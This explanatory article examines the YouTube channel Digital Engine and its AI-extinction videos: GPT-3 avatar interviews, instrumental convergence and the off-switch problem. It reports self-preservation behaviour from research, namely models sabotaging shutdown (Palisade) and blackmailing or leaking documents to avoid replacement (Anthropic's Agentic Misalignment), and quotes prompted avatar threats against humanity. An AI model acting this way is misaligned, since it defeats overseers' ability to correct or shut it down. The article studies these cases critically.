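# Digital Engine, a YouTube channel on the dangers of AI

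## What Digital Engine is and what it has published since 2021

Digital Engine is an English-language YouTube channel about robots and artificial intelligence. Its makers began with tours of new machines, and in most of their recent videos they argue that AI could kill everyone. They combine footage of humanoid robots with clips of well-known researchers, and in 2022 they added a computer-generated talking face that delivered a chatbot's answers. By February 2026 the channel had about 581,000 subscribers.

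Superintelligence, the central term in the later videos, means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Some people who build the technology take that chance seriously. Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk on a level with nuclear war. When Fortune (2026) asked her how likely it was, she answered, "It's not zero." Most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

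A language model is a program trained on text to produce a likely continuation of the text it is given, called the prompt. The prompt includes the earlier turns of a conversation and shapes the answer. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, generated the AI's lines in the channel's 2022 interviews.

Journalists have written little about Digital Engine, so its history has to come mostly from the channel's own titles and descriptions. The social-media tracking company LunarCrush keeps the fullest collection of these, a page titled *Digital Engine* that lists about thirty uploads from April 2021 to February 2026. The list is incomplete, and one entry, a short clip about saying "67", seems to belong to another channel.

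### From parkour to extinction

The titles as they stood in February 2026 show the change of subject. "Engagements" are LunarCrush's own count of activity on a video, not YouTube's view count.

| Date | Title | Engagements |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The most dangerous AI robots are more hidden | 2.5 million |
| July 2021 | AI robots take off with Boston Dynamics | 7.4 million |
| January 2022 | Ameca and the most realistic AI robots | 5.8 million |
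| June 2022 | This AI says it's conscious and experts are starting to agree | 8.0 million |
| July 2022 | Stunning AI shows how it would kill 90% | 9.6 million |
| September 2022 | This intense AI anger is exactly what experts warned of | 9.2 million |
| November 2022 | AI robot terrifies officials, explains our illusion | 9.6 million |
| July 2023 | GPT-5 AI spy shows how it can destroy the US in a day | 1.1 million |
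| October 2024 | Expert shows AI doesn't want to kill us, it has to | 4.1 million |
| December 2024 | China's slaughterbots show WW3 would kill us all | 3.3 million |
| July 2025 | AI's first kill and why top experts predict our extinction | 2.5 million |
| January 2026 | AI robot given deadly power does exactly what experts warned | 0.7 million |

The early videos are mostly good-humored. The July 2021 video's description links to microscopic robots from Cornell University and to a YouTuber who taught a robot dog to pee beer. Subjects in February 2022 included robotic surgery and a toilet that detects disease. But danger was also a subject from the start. In the April 2021 video's description, the makers asked whether Elon Musk could be right that superhuman AI was only about five years away, and linked to an interview with GPT-3.

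In May 2022 the makers turned to machine consciousness, with a video on whether AI was already "slightly conscious", as OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested. In the June video, an avatar made with the Synthesia service spoke GPT-3's answers. More avatar interviews followed in July, September and October. Four of the five listed videos from June to November 2022 reached at least 8 million engagements, and no video before or since has done so. In November the makers announced a second channel, Go Rogue.

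From 2023, the channel turned to threats to states and then to humanity as a whole. The July 2023 description linked to an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and to the extinction statement that Ibrahim signed. A video that November covered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and one in December covered the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A March 2025 video was about how AI would "spark WW3", and a title from early January 2026 begins "Why it will eat us alive". The last upload on the list, from 7 February 2026, is titled "Atlas robot acrobatics show we're close to disaster". Atlas is a Boston Dynamics robot, and the channel had featured its parkour as entertainment in July 2021.

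Digital Engine is easy to confuse with another channel, InsideAI. PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots* describes how InsideAI persuaded an AI-controlled robot to shoot the channel's presenter in a December 2025 video called "ChatGPT in a real robot does what experts warned". Digital Engine used nearly the same phrase a month later.

### The claims that recur

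The most common claim is that experts agree. Seven of the titles on LunarCrush's list include "expert" or "experts", and three more include "Godfather of AI", a nickname for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The descriptions cite eminent experts: Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. But a title such as "why top experts predict our extinction" leaves out the majority that The Philadelphia Inquirer describes.

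Since 2024 the channel's main argument has been instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an AI the same subgoals, including staying switched on and gaining power. Whatever its goal, an AI cannot reach it if someone switches it off, and it will usually do better with more money, computers and influence. People may be in the way of both subgoals. The argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious, which is the point of the October 2024 title. But the "has to" in that title overstates the argument by turning a pressure that would act on many kinds of AI into a certainty. In December 2024 the makers cited Russell on common subgoals such as survival. In July 2025 they cited research by the AI company Anthropic and University College London, which they summarized as finding that all the top AIs will cause harm to avoid being shut down.

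The makers also claim that governments and companies are racing each other toward weapons and systems nobody can control. Two of the titles use the word "Slaughterbots", which comes from a 2017 short film about swarms of small autonomous drones that kill people. In an August 2024 video, the makers called a $500 billion AI project "our greatest extinction risk". They have also repeatedly insisted that time is short, with the five-year question of 2021, "sudden and soon" in October 2025, and "closer than you think" in January 2026.

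The channel's video titles in May and June 2022 suggested that AI was conscious, but by October its makers were telling viewers flatly that GPT-3 was not.

### The audience

Digital Engine had 581,000 subscribers in February 2026, about 35,000 (6.4%) more than a year earlier. An entry for August 2024 on LunarCrush's page gives 498,000. If that number dates from the upload and belongs to this channel, the channel gained more subscribers between August 2024 and February 2025 than in the following year.

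Viewing has fallen much further from its peak. The eight listed videos of 2022 drew between 3.8 and 9.6 million engagements each, about 7 million on average. The six full-length ones of 2024 drew between 0.3 and 4.1 million, about 2 million on average. The older videos' extra time online probably explains little of the gap. YouTube's page for *Stunning AI shows how it would kill 90%. w Elon Musk* (2022) showed 8,840,283 views in a copy from April 2024, and LunarCrush's count for it was 9.6 million engagements nearly two years later. If views and engagements track each other at all closely, most of its audience came early. Several entries from late 2025 and 2026 show only 34,000 to 39,000 engagements, but these counts look like they were taken soon after upload, so they don't reliably show how the videos did in the end.

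AdvertiseCast's *Digital Engine*, an undated listing for potential sponsors, promises 750,000 views per video and one video a month. It describes the audience as 89% male, with a median age of 41 and 55% of viewers in the United States. Libsyn's *Digital Engine*, a second undated listing, promises a million views.

Digital Engine is one of the larger YouTube channels devoted to the dangers of AI. Species, a channel with similar themes, has more than 300,000 subscribers. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours reported that a single video about superintelligence on its channel, AI in Context, has had more than 10 million views. General science channels are much larger. Veritasium, which AI safety groups have approached about videos on AI's dangers, has over 20 million subscribers.

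### Who makes it and who pays

Both advertising listings name the host as John Leaver, but AdvertiseCast lists Leaver as living in the United States and Libsyn in the United Kingdom. The listings are weaker evidence than two separate sources would be, because Libsyn bought AdvertiseCast in 2021 and both may come from the same form.

A John Leaver also co-founded Pindex, a British education venture that opened in early 2016. Schaffhauser's *Pindex Promises Pinterest for Educators* describes a site where teachers and students collected images, videos and documents on online boards and set quizzes on them. The actor and writer Stephen Fry was one of the four people involved. According to KitGuru's *Pindex is Stephen Fry's push for curated educational media*, Leaver started it out of frustration with the dull material his 10-year-old daughter brought home from school. Leaver had a background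 in video production and ran that part of the venture, while Fry gave creative direction and narrated the first film, a two-minute video on the Large Hadron Collider. Marshall's *Stephen Fry Launches Pindex, a “Pinterest for Education”* reported that the venture funded itself and already planned videos on robots and drones, with Fry expected to do several of the voiceovers.

The video descriptions make it very unlikely that the shared name is a coincidence. In October and November 2025 the makers thanked Fry and Hinton, and in the November description they asked viewers to help "make more videos like this" at Pindex's page on Patreon, a site where supporters pay creators directly. Both entries show 577,000 followers, which fits Digital Engine's count at the time, so they do not appear to come from another channel. There was an earlier sign in August 2024. Digital Engine published its video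 on the $500 billion project on the 8th, and a short version titled "Stephen Fry shows why Elon Musk's robots may kill us all" followed nine days later. The source lists in the two descriptions open with the same four items in the same order. The same people, or overlapping teams, evidently work on both Digital Engine and Pindex, but neither the listings nor the descriptions name an owner of Digital Engine.

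Digital Engine's traceable income comes mainly from sponsors. Brilliant, which sells online courses in mathematics and science, appears as a sponsor from May 2022 to January 2026. Ground News, a service for comparing news coverage, appears in 2024 and 2025. The channel also has its own Patreon page, and it advertised for staff in October 2024 and July 2025.

In April 2024, the makers introduced "a new project to avoid our extinction" at the top of that month's video description, where a sponsor's link would normally have gone. They invited experts to write in through a website, aisafetypath.org, and said they would love to hear from anyone who could fund them "on a larger scale". Such funders now exist. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, has paid for 30 media projects since it launched an accelerator in 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and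 its application form mentions spending $100,000 a month. The newspaper does not mention Digital Engine, which by then had been funding its videos on the dangers of AI through sponsorship for years.

### What it asks of viewers

In 2021 the makers asked viewers to comment and subscribe, explaining that they were new to YouTube. In January 2022 they recommended the charity GiveDirectly. Later they asked viewers to sign up for trial subscriptions to a sponsor's product and to give monthly support.

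The request became political in October 2025, when the description of that month's video opened by asking viewers to sign the statement on superintelligence "alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio". The November description repeated the request. The statement, which the Future of Life Institute published that October, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This gave viewers who had just watched a film about sudden extinction a way to act, by supporting a specific policy that many AI researchers and every leading AI company would dispute.

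### Two videos with two titles

A video's title can greatly affect how many people watch it. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, told a gathering of creators that a video about an AI resorting to blackmail flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". He said it then drew 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Digital Engine has also changed video titles. Two cases are known, and in the clearer one the newer title is milder. The video was uploaded on 19 April 2024, and its title three weeks later is preserved in a Lifeboat Foundation repost of 11 May, *$100b Slaughterbots. Godfather of AI shows how AI will kill us* (2024). The full title ended with "how to avoid it". In LunarCrush's list of February 2026, the video was called "Godfather of AI shows why slaughterbots are a bad idea". The alarming title very probably came first, although the video could have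 had a different one on the day of the upload.

It is harder to tell which title came first for the video of 6 October 2022. LunarCrush lists it as "Angry AI", while a copy of the YouTube page saved by June 2024 at the latest has Digital Engine's *No, this angry AI isn't fake (see comment), w Elon Musk* (2022). A viewer's comment on that copy mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, so the page was saved too late to establish the video's original title. The longer title is a reply to viewers who doubted that the AI's words were real. They may have doubted this video, in which case the title was added after the upload, or they may have doubted the angry interview from the month before.

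## The 2022 interviews with an "angry" GPT-3 avatar

From June to November 2022, Digital Engine published a series of videos in which a computer-generated face spoke answers written by GPT-3. In the September video, the face said that robots would destroy humanity. Some viewers thought the channel's makers had invented the speech, and in October the makers responded by publishing records of the chat. There is little reason to doubt that GPT-3 produced the words. Whether they meant what the videos' titles suggested depends mostly on how people make such interviews.

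### What the avatars said

The first interview, *This AI says it's conscious and experts are starting to agree*, appeared on 5 June. A Lifeboat Foundation repost with the same title preserves the video's description, in which the makers credit GPT-3 with every answer "except the brief joke at the end". No transcript seems to exist, so the title is the only evidence of what GPT-3 wrote about being conscious.

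The July video is a little better documented. A machine-made summary of *Stunning AI shows how it would kill 90%. w Elon Musk* lists its main ideas: an AI that outgrew people might decide it no longer needed them, self-replicating nanorobots could destroy the biosphere, and an AI might hide how intelligent it was. The summary doesn't separate GPT-3's lines from the narrator's or explain the 90%, which may have been added to the title later. A blog post from the month of the upload, Aureaform's *Stunning AI shows how it would remove humans. w Elon Musk* (2022), has the same description as the video under a softer title. The blogger could have softened it, but more likely the makers renamed the video, as they did two others, this time choosing a harsher title.

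VoiceTube, a site for learning English from videos, has full subtitles for the September video. They have no title or date, but they match its description, which Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The description links to an article on the benefits of curiosity and a paper by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the narrator discusses both subjects.

Most of the AI's lines in that video are mild. When asked for a Star Wars story about the future with AI, it wrote one in which Yoda foresees an era of peace, then explained that the Jedi represented AI. When asked which famous person it would most like to date, it chose the actor Emma Watson and said it wouldn't mind dating Elon Musk at the same time. At the end it praised the courses of Brilliant, the video's sponsor.

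The outburst follows a clip in which Ameca, a humanoid robot built by Engineered Arts, says that the hardest part of being a robot is making sure it doesn't hurt or scare people by accident. The narrator warns that things are about to get out of control. The avatar then speaks on behalf of "the humanoid robots formed from plastic and metal", who know their creators' secrets and fears and "will use that knowledge to destroy them". The interviewer asks whether this is a joke, and then whether something is wrong. The avatar answers that the robots are "tired of being treated like property". When the interviewer offers to help it see that humans aren't so bad, it refuses and adds that "we will not rest until the human race is extinguished".

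In the October follow-up, the makers evidently asked GPT-3 why it had been angry. Viewers quoted some of the answers in comments on the copy of Digital Engine's page. In one, the avatar said its creators "saw me as nothing more than a tool to be used". In another, it said that getting angry so easily was a sign of "something wrong with my emotional state".

### From a typed prompt to a talking face

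Digital Engine's makers named their tools but described the process only briefly. *The GPT-3 Leta video series*, by the AI consultant Alan Thompson, explains the process in detail for a series of avatar interviews made with the same tools.

The interviewer begins by typing a prompt. An OpenAI employee wrote in The Pudding (2021) that GPT-3 usually continues "Hello my name" with "is". It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until it has a whole reply. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely fragment, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

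The interviewer then types the next question under the reply, and the whole conversation goes back to GPT-3 as a new, longer prompt. GPT-3 has no other memory of the conversation. The version Thompson used could take in about 1,430 words at a time, and it did nothing between prompts.

Next, the interviewer pastes the replies into Synthesia. Thompson's *Synthesia* (2024) describes how the company films an actor reading a script of about 265 words, which takes about five minutes, and software turns the film into a face that can speak almost any text. The voice comes from a separate program, not the actor. So GPT-3 had no part in the avatar's expression or tone of voice. The avatar also couldn't hold a live conversation, because thirty seconds of speech took about five minutes to process. For the September video, Digital Engine's makers used one of Synthesia's human-like avatars and also built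 one that looked like Tesla's robot.

In the final step, editing, the makers chose which replies to keep, what order to put them in and what to show around them. In September they put the threats right after Ameca's gentle answers, and soon moved on to robots that learn to fight.

### Thompson's Leta

Thompson's avatar, Leta, had its first conversation in April 2021, more than a year before Digital Engine's first interview. Digital Engine's makers pointed doubtful viewers to Thompson's channel as evidence that an AI could talk like this. Leta, however, was friendly because it was prompted to be. One of the prompts Thompson published introduces "an uplifting and practical conversation" and describes Leta as "a nice bot" that is always "friendly, kind, and inspiring". To recreate Leta later with GPT-4, Thompson told the model that it was playing a part in a movie script.

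Thompson also disclosed that about one question in ten had to be asked again, and called this "a bit of 'cherry picking'". From about episode 37, each video ends with a recording of the full text chat. *Leta transcripts* covers every episode, and researchers can request the original text. Thompson left in an exchange where Leta couldn't work out what time a clock would show if its hands swapped places.

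The documentation is incomplete because the first 36 episodes ran on Emerson, a commercial chatbot built on GPT-3, whose hidden prompt Thompson never saw. Thompson made large claims about GPT-3's intelligence, including that it would easily beat some people in the top 0.1% on relevant parts of an IQ test. But when asked whether Leta was conscious, Thompson was unsure, and advised people to treat it as only a very good text predictor.

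Digital Engine's descriptions don't mention how often the makers repeated a question or which version of GPT-3 they used. The version could matter. Thompson preferred the original to a newer one that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, partly because the original had "fewer boundaries".

### Why GPT-3 could sound angry

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received. The makers explained in October that the text they gave it in September included lines from Musk and Ameca for it to respond to. The subtitles don't mark who is speaking, so the opening line about plastic and metal may be Ameca's, and GPT-3 may have continued in the same style.

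An invented example shows how much the framing can matter. Suppose someone types, "This is an interview with a robot that cheers up children in hospital," and then asks, "What do you think of the people who built you?" A likely continuation is, "I'm grateful to them, because they gave me a chance to help." If the same question follows "The robots had worked for ten years without rest. That night, one of them finally spoke," a likely continuation is, "They used us, and they will regret it." Neither framing contains an instruction to be grateful or resentful, but people have written many interviews like the first and many stories like the second, and the program has learned how each kind of text tends to continue.

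Once a hostile sentence is in the conversation, it becomes part of the next prompt. When the interviewer remarked that the AI wasn't normally this aggressive and asked if something was wrong, the prompt then included confirmation that the speaker was aggressive and a hint that it had a grievance, and GPT-3 generated one. The interviewer then offered help, which robots usually refuse in stories about a robot revolt.

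The narrator of the September video gave a similar explanation, saying that the AIs that wanted to protect people, date them and kill them were "all the same AI, just with slightly different prompts". This is hard to reconcile with the description, where the makers told viewers that similar questions "usually get similar answers", with some variation depending on settings and prior conversation. The prior conversation determined whether the AI answered as a Jedi or an exterminator. Ameca, then also running on GPT-3, gave a contrasting answer outside the channel in July 2023. When someone asked it about rebelling, it replied that it was happy with its situation, Fortune (2023) reported.

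Five of the comments on the October video trace the anger to the text GPT-3 learned from, especially people's own stories and fears about AI taking over. "Our own paranoia is turning into training data," one wrote. Another compared GPT-3 to a cassette tape playing back its training data, which goes too far, because GPT-3 can write sentences that nobody has written before. Training explains why GPT-3 could write a convincing threat, but not why a threat appeared in one conversation and a date with Emma Watson in another, since the training was the same for both.

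Another viewer asked how loaded the questions were, and some were very loaded. In the September video, GPT-3 first gave harmless reasons why an AI might date a human, such as learning about human culture. The interviewer then suggested that AIs could use their knowledge of emotions to control people, and that apparent affection "could be hiding something else". GPT-3 replied, "Yes, I think that I could use affection to manipulate people." The interviewer asked a chatbot from Facebook's owner a similarly loaded question, whether Facebook was one of the most harmful companies, and it answered, "Yes, definitely."

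### The makers' defence

The makers' main defence was that they never changed the AI's words. They posted screenshots of the GPT-3 chat, then added a screen recording and a copy of the code "to avoid any doubt". They compared the disbelief to early reactions to Boston Dynamics' robots, which some people had taken for computer graphics. They also told viewers that GPT-3 wasn't conscious and that the AI in the video wasn't dangerous. They wrote that they had tried to calm people's anxiety by using a less threatening avatar, including some jokes and stressing that the AI couldn't feel angry.

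This is a good defence of the interviews' authenticity. The makers had no need to fake a screen recording, because GPT-3 would write such things for anyone who framed the conversation in the right way. They also marked the lines from Musk and Ameca on the first page of the records, even though this detail does more than any other to make the anger look less spontaneous. They invited viewers to talk to GPT-3 themselves, but that check is weaker now because, as Thompson noted, OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 from its public testing page in July 2023.

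But a promise not to change the answers doesn't cover the questions. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine (2022) made nearly the same promise about an interview with LaMDA, a Google language model. Lemoine and a colleague joined several chat sessions into one and edited some of their own questions, but never LaMDA's replies. Since a reply depends on the text before it, editing a question can make an unchanged answer look different. There is no sign that Digital Engine's makers rewrote their questions, but they did choose which exchanges to show. Most people who watched in September had no way of knowing that GPT-3 was responding to lines from Musk and a robot. The makers described the records they published as those of the GPT-3 chat, though the October video also included an interview with LaMDA.

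Even a complete and honest record couldn't show that GPT-3 was angry. A statement is evidence of a feeling only if the speaker would be less likely to make it without the feeling. If a usually calm person shouts that they are furious, that is evidence of anger because they rarely do it. GPT-3 would write furious lines after one prompt and affectionate ones after another, so its words are good evidence of what was in the prompt and very weak evidence of anything else. The same goes for its praise of Brilliant, which the narrator admitted sounded "a bit too good to be true". If GPT-3 had written a calm denial of having any feelings, that would have been equally uninformative, so the makers' statement that it wasn't conscious needs other support.

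The records are also weak evidence of a plan. The September speech contains threats but no steps for carrying them out. When asked how an AI could reach nuclear keys that had no network connection, GPT-3 did suggest a method, but only a drone or a robotic arm, plus a way past the guards. It wasn't working on the problem before the question or after its answer.

The September video holds up better as a more modest warning that GPT-3 was unreliable. The narrator introduced the outburst as funny but also as an example of "accidentally sending AI in the wrong direction". If a few lines in a prompt can turn a program's replies from helpful to murderous, that would matter a great deal if someone connected it to machinery. One of the viewers who saw GPT-3 as a recording reached the same conclusion, writing that it was not sentient "but it's still dangerous".

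### The disclaimers and the titles

The makers' titles are much less modest than this reading, and for most of the series their descriptions did little to correct them.

| Video | Title | What the makers told viewers in the description |
|---|---|---|
| June | This AI says it's conscious and experts are starting to agree | GPT-3 wrote every answer except one joke |
| July | Stunning AI shows how it would kill 90% | They used GPT-3, a Synthesia avatar and Flamingo, a DeepMind model |
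| September | This intense AI anger is exactly what experts warned of | Similar questions usually get similar answers |
| October | No, this angry AI isn't fake | GPT-3 isn't conscious, and the AI can't really feel angry |
| November | AI robot terrifies officials, explains our illusion | The AI "obviously isn't dangerous" |

The plain denial came in October, four months after the June title. In the November description, as LunarCrush lists it, the reassurance came after links to the sponsor, the makers' second channel, a castle and a seller of custom toy guns. Lifeboat Foundation's repost of that description, *AI robot terrifies officials, explains our illusion, with Elon Musk* (2022), ends with the toy guns and doesn't include the reassurance. Either the makers added it later or the repost cut it off, and either way some readers never saw it.

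In October, the makers wrote that some experts use frightening videos to get their message across, while others "stick to academic discussion and tend to be ignored". They said they were never sure of the right balance. That is a reasonable worry about tone, but it doesn't justify the September title, which presents the anger as real and as what experts had predicted. Instrumental convergence, the argument the channel later adopted, doesn't involve anger.

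### Can a model report on itself?

Chatbots without a face have since made statements like those of Digital Engine's avatars. In early 2025, dozens of ChatGPT users contacted a writer for Scientific American to ask whether the chatbot was conscious, because it had told them it was "waking up".

Researchers can now look inside a model and compare its internal process with its own account of it. When they studied how Anthropic's model Claude did simple arithmetic, they found a process quite unlike the method taught at school. But when asked how it had solved the problem, Claude described the school method. Jack Lindsey, who does this research at Anthropic, told Scientific American that people may not know how they do arithmetic in their heads either. But Lindsey guessed that a model describing its conscious experience is, "more likely than not", making it up.

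The October avatar's account of its own anger has the same weakness. It talked about uncaring creators and a faulty emotional state, as a person might when explaining why they lost their temper, and GPT-3 was trained on many such explanations. Lindsey thinks researchers are starting to be able to test whether a model's reports about itself are true. Such a test requires access to the model's internal workings, and a chat record contains only the text.

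## Expert clips, research findings and robot footage in the videos of 2023 to 2026

After the avatar interviews of 2022, Digital Engine's makers turned to famous researchers, new studies and footage of real robots. This made the videos easier to check, since most of the interviews and studies are public. The claims in the titles are often stronger than those in the sources.

### How the makers build a video

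In the video descriptions, under "Sources", the makers link to the long public interviews they excerpt, sometimes at a specific timestamp. In LunarCrush's copies of the descriptions, a link from January 2023 starts a discussion with Elon Musk about 24 minutes in, and one from December 2024 starts an interview with Geoffrey Hinton just under 30 minutes in. Several of the interviews come from Lex Fridman's podcast and The Diary of a CEO. The makers combine the excerpts with footage of humanoid robots. In 2023 these were Atlas, Ameca and Tesla's Optimus, and in 2024 they were machines from the start-ups Figure and 1X.

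Digital Engine's makers work fast. They released a video about Boston Dynamics' new electric Atlas two days after the company unveiled the robot on 17 April 2024. Haste may explain an error in the video's description, which Lifeboat Foundation reposted. They wrote "Figure 1 from OpenAI", but Figure is a separate company that used OpenAI's models to let its robot talk.

Short excerpts can leave out a speaker's conditions. In August 2025 the makers titled a video *Why the Godfather of AI says "We're toast."*, but their description adds the condition "without changes to AI". Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather" in the title, has put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to The Conversation, so he considers survival over that period much more likely.

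Musk is an awkward witness for a different reason, because he warns about AI while his companies develop it. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on powerful AI, and he has said the technology will hit people "like an asteroid", Fortune reported. That July he announced a new AI company, xAI, and Tesla builds one of the robots that appear in the videos. The subtitling site Amara has a copy of the March 2025 video titled *Robots get military training. "We are building terminators" - Elon Musk*, while LunarCrush lists it as "Why experts say AI will spark WW3". It isn't clear which title came first.

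No scene in these videos can be confirmed as AI-generated. The makers named Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in the descriptions of two videos from early 2024, but OpenAI didn't release it to the public until that December, so any Sora footage probably came from OpenAI's own demonstrations. They uploaded the first of those videos four days before OpenAI announced Sora, so they must have edited its description afterwards. They kept using chatbots' words, and linked to "AI chat records" in June 2024. The "GPT-5 AI spy" in their July 2023 title can't have been GPT-5, which OpenAI released two years later.

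### The experts who are missing

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, as jai notes in the script of another video about AI risk. LeCun thinks fears of an AI takeover are misguided. Digital Engine's makers linked to a paper by LeCun in September 2022, but his name appears in none of the descriptions on LunarCrush's list from 2023 onwards. LunarCrush cuts the descriptions short, so his absence is weak evidence about any one video but stronger evidence across about twenty. The researchers named include Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jeffrey Ladish and Daniel Kokotajlo, all of whom have warned that AI could be catastrophic. The closest thing to a dissenting view is an essay by Mark Zuckerberg in favor of open-source AI.

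When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Five people are far too few to measure expert opinion, but someone who had learned about the subject from Digital Engine would probably have expected all five to say yes.

Some of the experts also belong to the same campaign. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Aguirre runs it. The institute posted the July 2025 video on its own website as *AI's first kill and why top experts predict our extinction* (2025), on the same date as the upload and without naming Digital Engine. A year earlier it had helped Pindex produce a Stephen Fry video, according to its *New $4 million grants program!* This doesn't show that the institute paid for or shaped Digital Engine's video. But two members of one organization are weaker evidence that experts agree than two people who reached the same view separately.

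### The AI that "got Sam Altman fired"

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Mollman, 2023). Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that AI safety was central to the firing, and that Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had disagreed about how fast to commercialize the technology (Fortune, 2023). A week later, Fortune (2023) reported that Musk, who had helped recruit Sutskever to OpenAI, wanted to know what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman.

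Reuters offered a possible answer in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster, sources say* (2023). Its sources described a letter to the board about a discovery. Some at OpenAI thought a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems, might be a breakthrough. Reuters presented the letter as one of a longer list of grievances. A source told The Verge that the board never received it.

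On 30 December, Digital Engine's makers published "This is the dangerous AI that got Sam Altman fired". The "dangerous AI" is probably Q*. The first source in the description is a blog post by Bengio, which the makers summarized as being about a much shorter wait for human-level AI.

The law firm WilmerHale then investigated the firing. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary in *Review completed & Altman, Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI* (2024). WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. It also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, or the pace of development, which contradicts the video's title.

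OpenAI commissioned the review and never released the full report, which is some reason for caution. But critics of Altman have told a similar story. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the firing, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to an account on Slashdot based on people familiar with his thinking, Sutskever had lost faith that OpenAI could handle the responsibility of building human-level AI with Altman in charge. Safety mattered to these people mainly because they thought they couldn't trust Altman with it. The inside story is still incomplete. According to *New video from AI in Context*, the makers of a later film about the firing approached several former board members and executives but got no interviews.

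The title was a guess that many people shared when the makers chose it. The review made that guess out of date ten weeks later. The makers have renamed several other videos, but this one still had the same title in February 2026.

### Does AI "have to" kill us?

The title of an October 2024 video, "Expert shows AI doesn't want to kill us, it has to", refers to instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro set out a version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), before the channel existed. Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, discussed it in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021).

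The argument starts with an AI that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one that best serves its goal. Russell's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it accepts that risk, its chance of delivering the coffee is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it disables the switch first, its chance is 90%. The robot disables the switch because that makes the coffee more likely to arrive, not out of fear or love of life.

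The same calculation works for a robot that sorts parcels or an AI that looks for cancer drugs, so very different goals lead to the same subgoal. Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues put the idea into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a much simplified version, an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to favor any of the four outcomes, staying on is the better choice for three goals out of four. Money, computers and influence also keep options open.

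The argument's last step concerns people, who control the switches and use land, energy and materials that an AI could use for something else. A sufficiently capable AI might therefore achieve its goals more easily without them.

The best-known objection is that this treats AI too much like an animal. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never needed to evolve, so it didn't develop a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that comes with one. A good reply is that the coffee robot has no survival instinct either, since the argument derives self-preservation from the robot's goal. But the argument assumes that the AI has a stable goal and plans around it, which is much less certain. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) traces the fear to the idea of a machine that wants something,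 and questions whether a machine can want anything. The essay is skeptical of the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim, made to an audience at Davos, that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive". Digital Engine's makers cited Harari in August 2024.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Ladish's organization, Palisade Research, gave language models simple tasks and warned them that they would be shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told not to. But the results varied widely between models and depended on the wording and position of the instruction. One writer on Human Progress responded that the findings showed behavior highly sensitive to context and no stable drive for self-preservation. That seems a fair reading of the models of 2025, but it is only partly reassuring, since a model that sabotages its off switch in some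 contexts is still dangerous in those.

Even an AI with a fixed goal doesn't have to resist being switched off. Suppose the coffee robot scores 100 points for a delivery and loses 30 for touching the switch. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 72 points on average, compared with 60 for disabling it. A subtler solution is to make the robot unsure what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell showed that such a robot can have a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so suggests that it was about to make a mistake. Nobody yet knows how to build such safeguards reliably into an AI much more capable than people, so the argument remains a serious reason for worry.

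It doesn't show that an AI "has to" kill people, though. That would be true only if the AI had a firm goal, every safeguard failed, and killing people worked better than persuading them, hiding from them or paying them.

### What "AI's first kill" was

For the July 2025 video, the makers cited the Anthropic study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies.

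In the main experiment, each model worked as an email assistant at an invented company, with a goal such as promoting American competitiveness. It could learn from the company's emails that an executive with different aims planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often it tried blackmail.

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
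|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (adapted scenario) | 12% |
| o3 (adapted scenario) | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted scenario) | 1% |

Nobody had instructed the models to do harm, and rates of 80% or 96% are alarming even in an invented company. But the makers left out the range, from 96% down to 1%, when they summarized the result as "all the top AIs will cause harm". The threat of shutdown was only one trigger. Some models leaked confidential documents when the company's plans conflicted with their goal, even without a threat to replace them. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, the models did not cause harm.

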